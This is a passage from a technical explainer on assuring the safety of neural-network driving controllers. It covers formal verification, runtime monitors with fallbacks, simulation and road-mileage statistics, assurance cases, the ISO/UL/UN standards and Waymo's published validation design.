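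*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) covers a much smaller set of images. It takes an image from a known position on a simulated or recorded lap and varies the strength of one disturbance. The verifier divides the range of strengths into 16 parts and calculates how far the steering can move from its value for the clear image. The study then compares the result with a budget for steering error. This is stronger than testing a few strengths because it also covers every strength between them. However, the positions are still samples, taken at every eighth control step, and the proof covers only the chosen kind of disturbance. The study describes such evidence as one part of a safety case.

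Statistical testing of whole drives needs no description of the images and works for networks of any size. The resulting bound holds only for drives from the same distribution as the tests, and simulated images may differ from what a real camera records.

### Adding a monitor and a switch

A monitor that can hand control to another controller turns the car into a hybrid system, which has both a continuous state and a mode, such as "network driving" or "expert driving". Verification is harder when a reachable set lies across the switching threshold, because some of its states lead to a switch and others do not, so the analysis has to follow both cases. If this happens at ten steps in a row, there can be 1,024 sequences of modes. Merging the sets limits the number of sequences but adds over-approximation.

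Every rule that depends on past events adds to the state that the proof has to track. If the monitor needs three high readings in a row, the state must include a count of consecutive high readings. A minimum holding time adds a clock, and a stored backup plan adds all its commands. The verifier also has to analyse the monitor itself, which for an ensemble of five networks means bounding how much their outputs disagree. Dropout sampling is random, so a proof would have to cover every possible sample or give only a probabilistic guarantee. If the expert is an MPC, the analysis also has to bound the solution of an optimisation problem.

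The competition's aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, illustrates the difficulty even though it has no monitor or fallback. Nine networks advise a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft, and the previous advice determines which network is used next. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for this switching, so their developers wrote special algorithms. CROWN-Reach, the only other participant in this benchmark, checks that all states in a set lead to the same advice, so the analysis does not have to branch.

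The pilot's reaction is also uncertain, because most advice permits several accelerations. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but the aircraft do not stay apart if the pilot always chooses the one that brings them closest. Neither rule covers a pilot who chooses differently each time, and a different choice may change the later advice. A driver who takes over from a network would be at least as hard to model.

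The proof for a Simplex architecture is simpler because it can leave out the network and allow for every command the steering can carry out. Suppose detection and switching take 0.32 seconds in total, and the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared. A car that starts parallel to the lane can move 0.31 metres sideways before the expert takes over, and another 0.31 metres while the expert stops that movement. With 0.85 metres of room on each side, the monitor would have to intervene whenever the car was more than about 24 centimetres off centre, even if the network was driving well.

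A bound on the network's output makes this less restrictive. If a verifier can show that the network's steering never causes more than 2 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, the total movement falls from 61 to 14 centimetres. The network could then drive up to 71 centimetres from the centre before the expert had to take over, provided the car was still parallel to the lane.

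## Evidence for a whole car in traffic

To prove that a lane-keeping car also avoids collisions, engineers have to add other road users to the model, and no equation specifies in advance how they will move. Engineers can either predict their movements or assume the worst case. This choice determines what the proof covers and how cautiously the car drives.

### Predictions and worst cases

Suppose a car follows another at v = 30 metres per second and starts to brake 0.3 seconds after the car in front does. The follower brakes at b and the car in front at c. If c is at least as large as b, the follower needs a gap of at least

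0.3v + v²/2b − v²/2c

The table gives the gap under different assumptions. (The second row needs a separate calculation, because there the follower brakes harder than the car in front.)

| Assumption about the car in front | Follower's braking (m/s²) | Smallest safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its speed | Any | 0 |
| It brakes at up to 4 m/s² | 8 | 0.4 |
| It brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 8 | 9 |
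| It brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 6 | 28 |
| It stops instantly, as in a crash | 8 | 65 |

With the constant-speed prediction, a proof would allow a gap of one metre at 108 kilometres per hour, and the guarantee would end as soon as the driver in front braked. The last row covers even a pile-up, but it requires a gap of more than two seconds, or 60 metres at this speed. In busy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into that space and the car would have to drop back each time. The difference between 9 and 28 metres comes entirely from the follower's own brakes and tyres, so a proof about traffic still needs a bound on grip.

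A car cannot drive on a two-way road if it must stay safe whatever other drivers do. Two cars might approach each other, each at 25 metres per second, with 2 metres between their sides. If the oncoming driver swerves with a sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the oncoming car crosses that gap in 0.8 seconds, while the cars come 41 metres closer. Braking would not prevent the crash. Engineers therefore have to assume that oncoming drivers keep to their side, and the safety guarantee holds only while they do.

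A branching plan is a compromise between planning for the predicted outcome and planning for the worst case. It begins with one shared sequence of commands, because the outcome is not yet known, and then has a separate continuation for each possible outcome. The optimiser may choose only a beginning from which every continuation is still feasible. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with reactive planning, in which the car follows its ordinary plan until it detects an event such as a cut-in and then switches to a fallback.

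For example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 15 metres per second, and a parked van hides the kerb until the car is 12 metres away. If the planner predicts an empty crossing, the car keeps its speed and cannot stop for a pedestrian. If it assumes that somebody will step out, the car stops every time. With a branching plan, the car slows just enough to be able to stop once it can see the kerb. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, this means

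0.3v + v²/16 ≤ 12

which gives a speed of 11.7 metres per second. The car loses little time and can still stop if someone is there.

The guarantee covers only the outcomes the designers listed, and only if the car recognises the right one by the branching point. Zheng and colleagues mention a probability of 0.95 as an illustrative threshold for treating another driver's intention as settled. At that threshold, the car would misjudge the intention once in 20 cases even if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. A car makes this decision many times an hour, so that is far too often unless the plan can still recover from the mistake. Zheng and colleagues also find that methods for physical hazards typically have formal guarantees, while methods for unfamiliar or hard-to-interpret situations rely heavily on tests.

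### Testing in simulated traffic

A simulated scenario specifies a road, the other road users and a range for each quantity that can vary, such as the speed of a car that cuts in. Engineers run the controller in many variations of the scenario and count the failures. Recorded traffic is the simplest source of scenarios, but *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the driverless taxi operator Waymo, describes replaying it as insufficient because the recorded vehicles don't react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original one did, the recorded car behind drives into it. Simulated drivers that react to the tested car avoid this problem, but engineers then have to show that these drivers behave like real ones.

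The failure rate within a scenario is not a crash rate. To get a crash rate, engineers have to add up, over all scenarios,

how often the scenario occurs × probability of a crash in it

In the red-light tests by Janssen and colleagues (2026), 12 of the 160 runs with the MPC fallback (7.5%) ended in a collision. If those runs were independent random draws, the true collision probability could be roughly 4% to 13%. If a car met a driver running a red light once every million kilometres, an invented figure, this scenario alone would cause a crash about every 13 million kilometres, with a range of roughly 8 to 25 million. Only data from real roads can show how often such encounters happen.

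Testing random variations spends most of the computing time on easy cases. A search for failures instead uses optimisation to find the moment, speed and angle of a cut-in that leave the smallest gap between the cars. The cross-entropy method that Lee and colleagues used to set a threshold could do this. Engineers can then study and fix the specific failures found. The search has to be limited to plausible behaviour, since otherwise it will find collisions that no controller could avoid, such as when a car jumps into the lane one metre ahead. Because the search targets dangerous cases, the share of failures it finds can't be used to estimate how often they happen on the road. Finding no failures doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

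Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects the result. Suppose a crash happens only if the car in front brakes very hard and the gap is unusually short, and each of these has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Crashes then occur in one encounter in a million. To estimate that rate to within about 10%, engineers need around 100 crashes, or 100 million ordinary runs. If they instead simulate hard braking and short gaps with a probability of 1 in 10 each, one run in 100 ends in a crash. Each crash then counts with a weight of

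(0.001 / 0.1)² = 0.0001

and 10,000 runs give the same precision.

The saving depends on knowing what causes the crashes. Suppose the car also fails to see certain pedestrians, and this causes nine crashes per million encounters. The engineers did not make these crashes more common, so the 10,000 runs would contain an average of 0.09 of them. About 91% of the time, the runs would contain none, and the engineers would estimate a rate near one in a million when the true rate was ten times as high.

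Splitting requires less advance knowledge of what causes crashes. It divides the path to a crash into stages. For example, one encounter in 100 might bring the cars within two seconds of colliding, one in 100 of those within one second, and one in 100 of those to a crash. The simulator copies the runs that reach each stage and continues them with new random events. About 30,000 partial runs per stage would match the precision of 100 million complete ones, provided the copies diverge enough to count as independent. But a pedestrian the car never detects is still a problem, because the method works only if the measure of danger rises before the crash.

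With enough computing power, sample size is no longer the main problem in simulation. Waymo reports using an automated critic to look for bad driving in tens of billions of simulated miles. At a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, 10 billion miles would contain about 100 fatal crashes, enough to estimate the rate within the simulation to about 10%. If the simulated drivers were more attentive than real ones, that estimate could still be wrong for real roads, and simulating more miles would not correct it.

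### How far a car has to drive

Real driving removes the simulator's assumptions but takes a long time. Suppose engineers want to show that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate for human drivers. If crashes occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving d miles without one is e^(−λd). Setting this to 5% gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

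d = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

This is the zero-failure rule again, with miles in place of runs, and it requires 300 million miles. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day at an average of 30 miles per hour would need 1,000 days. Any fatal crash along the way increases the distance:

| Fatal crashes observed | Miles needed for 95% confidence (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 474 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 5 | 1,051 |

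Driving these distances shows only that the car is no worse than the target. If the car really had 20% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, it would have to drive about 6.8 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing, at the same confidence level, that it was any safer than they are.

By August 2026, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Even with no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would still be 1.5 per 100 million miles.

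Less severe crashes are more frequent, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. The company had driven well over 100 million miles by then. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. If human drivers would have had ten such crashes over the same distance, a system no safer than they are would have a 0.05% probability of having at most one. The comparison with human drivers is harder to get right, because it has to match the roads, hours and weather and count crashes in the same way. The figure also covers the whole system, including its sensors, maps and choice of where to operate, so it can't show how much the learned planner or any check on it contributed.

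Miles driven with a supervising driver are weaker evidence of a driverless car's safety than driverless miles. The driver may correct a mistake before it causes a crash, or prevent the situation in which the car would have made it. Waymo therefore argues that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace driverless miles.

### Why an update weakens the evidence

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same for every mile. Over 1,000 days a manufacturer will probably change the software many times, and the miles driven before a change are evidence about the earlier version.

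Suppose a car has completed 300 million miles without a fatal crash, and an update changes only how it passes roadworks with a missing lane marking. The car meets such roadworks once every million miles. If the new version crashes fatally in 1% of these encounters, it has one such crash per 100 million miles, which is as many as the target allows for all causes combined. The old record can't reveal this risk, because the old version handled these roadworks differently.

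The 300 million miles contain about 300 such encounters, which engineers can rerun in simulation with the new version instead of starting again from zero. If it passes all 300, its failure rate in such encounters is below 1% with 95% confidence, and the original bound is nearly restored. The argument now depends on the simulator being accurate and on the update having no effect outside these encounters.

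Retraining a neural policy makes that second condition hard to meet, since it can change every weight and therefore every command. A small change in steering also leads the car to slightly different states, where it receives different inputs. Engineers have to recompute any stability certificate or verified reachable set for the new weights. The check described by Hose and colleagues is much better suited to updates because its safety proof holds for any network, but retraining may still change how often the controller rejects plans and the car relies on its backup.

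### An assurance case for lane keeping

An assurance case, or safety case, connects this evidence to a claim about the car. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for such arguments, including one for a safety monitor around a machine-learning component.

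Consider a full-size version of the lane-keeping car. Its network imitates an MPC with tightened constraints, and the controller checks every plan and stores a backup. A monitor can hand control to an MPC that brakes while keeping the car in its lane. The top claim could be that the car has fewer than one unintended lane departure per million hours within its operational design domain: motorways without roadworks, in daylight, without ice, at 60 to 110 kilometres per hour. The claim then breaks down into links:

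| Link | What a proof can cover | What rests on tests or assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Nothing | Whether the car recognises ice, dusk and roadworks in time |
| Position in the lane | The effect of a bounded camera error | The bound on that error |
| Vehicle model | The effect of a bounded mismatch | The bound on the mismatch, including tyre grip |
| Controller | The modelled car stays within its limits | Timing and correct operation of the computer |
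| Monitor | A state-based switch acts before recovery becomes impossible | Missed and false alarms of an uncertainty monitor |
| Fallback | A valid plan exists in the model | Solving time, working sensors, a safe place to stop |
| Other road users | No collision if they move as assumed | How often they move differently |
| Independence of failures | Nothing | Analysis of shared parts, deliberate fault tests |
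| Operation | Nothing | Recorded alarms, interventions and departures |

Each entry in the middle column depends on one in the right-hand column. If the road is more slippery than the assumed bound, the proofs for the controller, the state-based switch and the fallback all stop applying, because they use the same vehicle model.

Breaking the claim down can save a great deal of testing. Showing directly that the car leaves its lane less than once per million hours takes 3 million hours without a departure. Suppose instead that the network gets into a dangerous situation at most once every 20,000 hours, that the monitor misses 1% of these situations, and that the fallback fails in 1% of the cases it receives. A departure then follows in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, of dangerous situations, which comes to one per million hours. At 95% confidence each, these figures take 60,000 hours without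 a dangerous situation for the network and about 300 successful trials each for the monitor and the fallback. (The confidence that all three hold together may be as low as 85%.)

The saving disappears if the failures have a common cause. Suppose low sun causes a tenth of the dangerous situations. In low sun the monitor misses half of them, since it uses the same camera, and the fallback fails in half of the rest. The probability of a departure in low sun is then 75%, and the overall figure rises from 2% to

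0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 9.3%

Departures would be nearly five times as frequent as claimed. The 300 trials would reveal the problem only if they included low sun. The assumption of independence is therefore probably the weakest part of the case. A second camera of the same type would do little to make failures independent, whereas radar, or a satellite position combined with a map, would at least fail for different reasons.

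Operating data can expose a wrong assumption long before there are enough crashes to reveal it. A thousand cars that each drive two hours a day complete 60,000 hours in a month. At the assumed rate, the fleet should get into about three dangerous situations in that time. If engineers count 12, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because the probability of seeing so many by chance is below 1 in 10,000. They can then narrow the operational design domain or withdraw the function. The count must include situations that the monitor missed, so the engineers need a way to find those in the recordings.

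### What the standards ask of a learned component

The main safety standards for road vehicles each cover different causes of harm. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault that changes one of the network's weights and makes the car swerve. According to the draft of the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), the standard does not address the nominal performance of these systems, so it does not cover a network that runs exactly as programmed but steers badly in a bend unlike any in its training data. It does require supporting processes such as verification, change management and the qualification of software components, which also apply to the software around a network.

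The badly handled bend falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard concerns hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification has a gap or the system does not perform well enough. A missed lane marking is a typical example. The standard gives guidance on design, verification, validation and monitoring in operation, for both driver assistance and full automation.

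ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards, neither of which was written mainly for machine learning. It has chapters on deriving safety requirements for the learned component, designing and checking its data, testing it virtually and physically, and validating and approving it again after retraining. For the lane-keeping network, engineers would have to state which bends and lighting conditions the data must contain, show that the data contain them, and explain how the remaining errors affect the car. The document calls for an assurance argument specific to each project rather than giving detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes quickly. It also does not cover the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

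UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case of products that operate without human supervision. UL describes it as a list of topics that the safety case must address, including the validation of machine learning. The standard prescribes no technology, sets no acceptable level of risk and has no pass-or-fail criteria. Manufacturers assess themselves against it and also use independent assessors. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for cars that take over the whole driving task, and recommends using UL 4600 and ISO 5083 alongside them.

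These standards therefore do not set a permitted approximation error for a network that replaces an MPC. A proof that the network stays within η of a robust MPC would be strong evidence in the argument, but the engineer would still have to justify η, the model and the operational design domain.

ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. The software part of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), is still current after a review in 2024, but the draft of Part 8 went to ballot on 14 October 2026, with voting open until early January 2027. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions predicted that the next edition of ISO 26262 would appear in 2027 and adapt the software requirements to machine learning.

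### The United Nations regulation

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The regulations consist of two texts with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada may turn into national law. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force.

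Draft Regulation No. 185, the binding text, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Countries have six months from the treaty notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within a defined operational design domain, even if a driver has to take over when asked. They do not cover a lane-keeping assistant that the driver supervises, so they would cover the running example only as part of a larger system. The manufacturer of a covered system needs an audited safety management system and a safety case. It must test the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report on safety after the cars go on sale.

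GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which collects reports of the negotiations, records that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach suits neural controllers, because a network could be trained to do well on any fixed set of tests, but it leaves much to the judgement of the authority that reviews the safety case.

The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers explain how they apply this comparison. They could use data on a group of real drivers or a description of how a good driver behaves, and the guidance would favour neither. Crash statistics for all drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so a car could be safer than the average and still be less safe than a careful driver. A description of good driving avoids this problem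 but needs a rule for each situation, such as how far from a parked van a careful driver would slow down.

Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for a working-group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 includes safety cases and end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions.

### What Waymo has disclosed

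In its 2025 and 2026 accounts, Waymo describes a large teacher network that learns to drive safely and comfortably, and a smaller student network that learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour. The student runs in the car, where a validation layer verifies the trajectories that the learned planner proposes. In 2026 Waymo described this layer as a separate, AI-based safety system that checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

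Neither account mentions a network that imitates an MPC. The teacher and student resemble approximate MPC in one respect, since an expert too slow for the car trains a faster copy. But the teacher is also a network, and it has no theorem about recursive feasibility or stability that could carry over to the student. The safety argument therefore has to rest on the validation layer, tests and the driving record. In that respect, the design is closer to the plan check of Hose and colleagues, or to the rule-based layer in *SafetyNet*, than to a network with a proven error bound.

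It is unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but the 2025 account also describes the planner's underlying model as producing "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on these signals to know where other road users are, an object that the model misses could be absent from both the plan and the check. Separate processing of lidar or radar data would reduce this risk, but the two accounts do not specify whether the layer has it. The same model also powers the simulator and the critic that grades the driving, so a blind spot could recur in the tests. The accounts also do not specify how often the layer intervenes, how many dangerous trajectories it misses or what the car does after a rejection, all of which an assurance case would need for its monitor and fallback links.

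Waymo has published more about how it decides to put cars on the road. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announced a paper with the company's criteria for judging whether a system is ready. Retrained versions go through simulation and then a safety review before release. In principle, this addresses the problem of updates, but the strength of the evidence again depends on the simulator.

Waymo contrasts its design with its rivals'. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, since even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is technically sound. A layer that checks a trajectory needs something to check it against, such as a list of detected objects and a map of the lanes, and a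 network that turns camera images directly into steering commands need not produce either.
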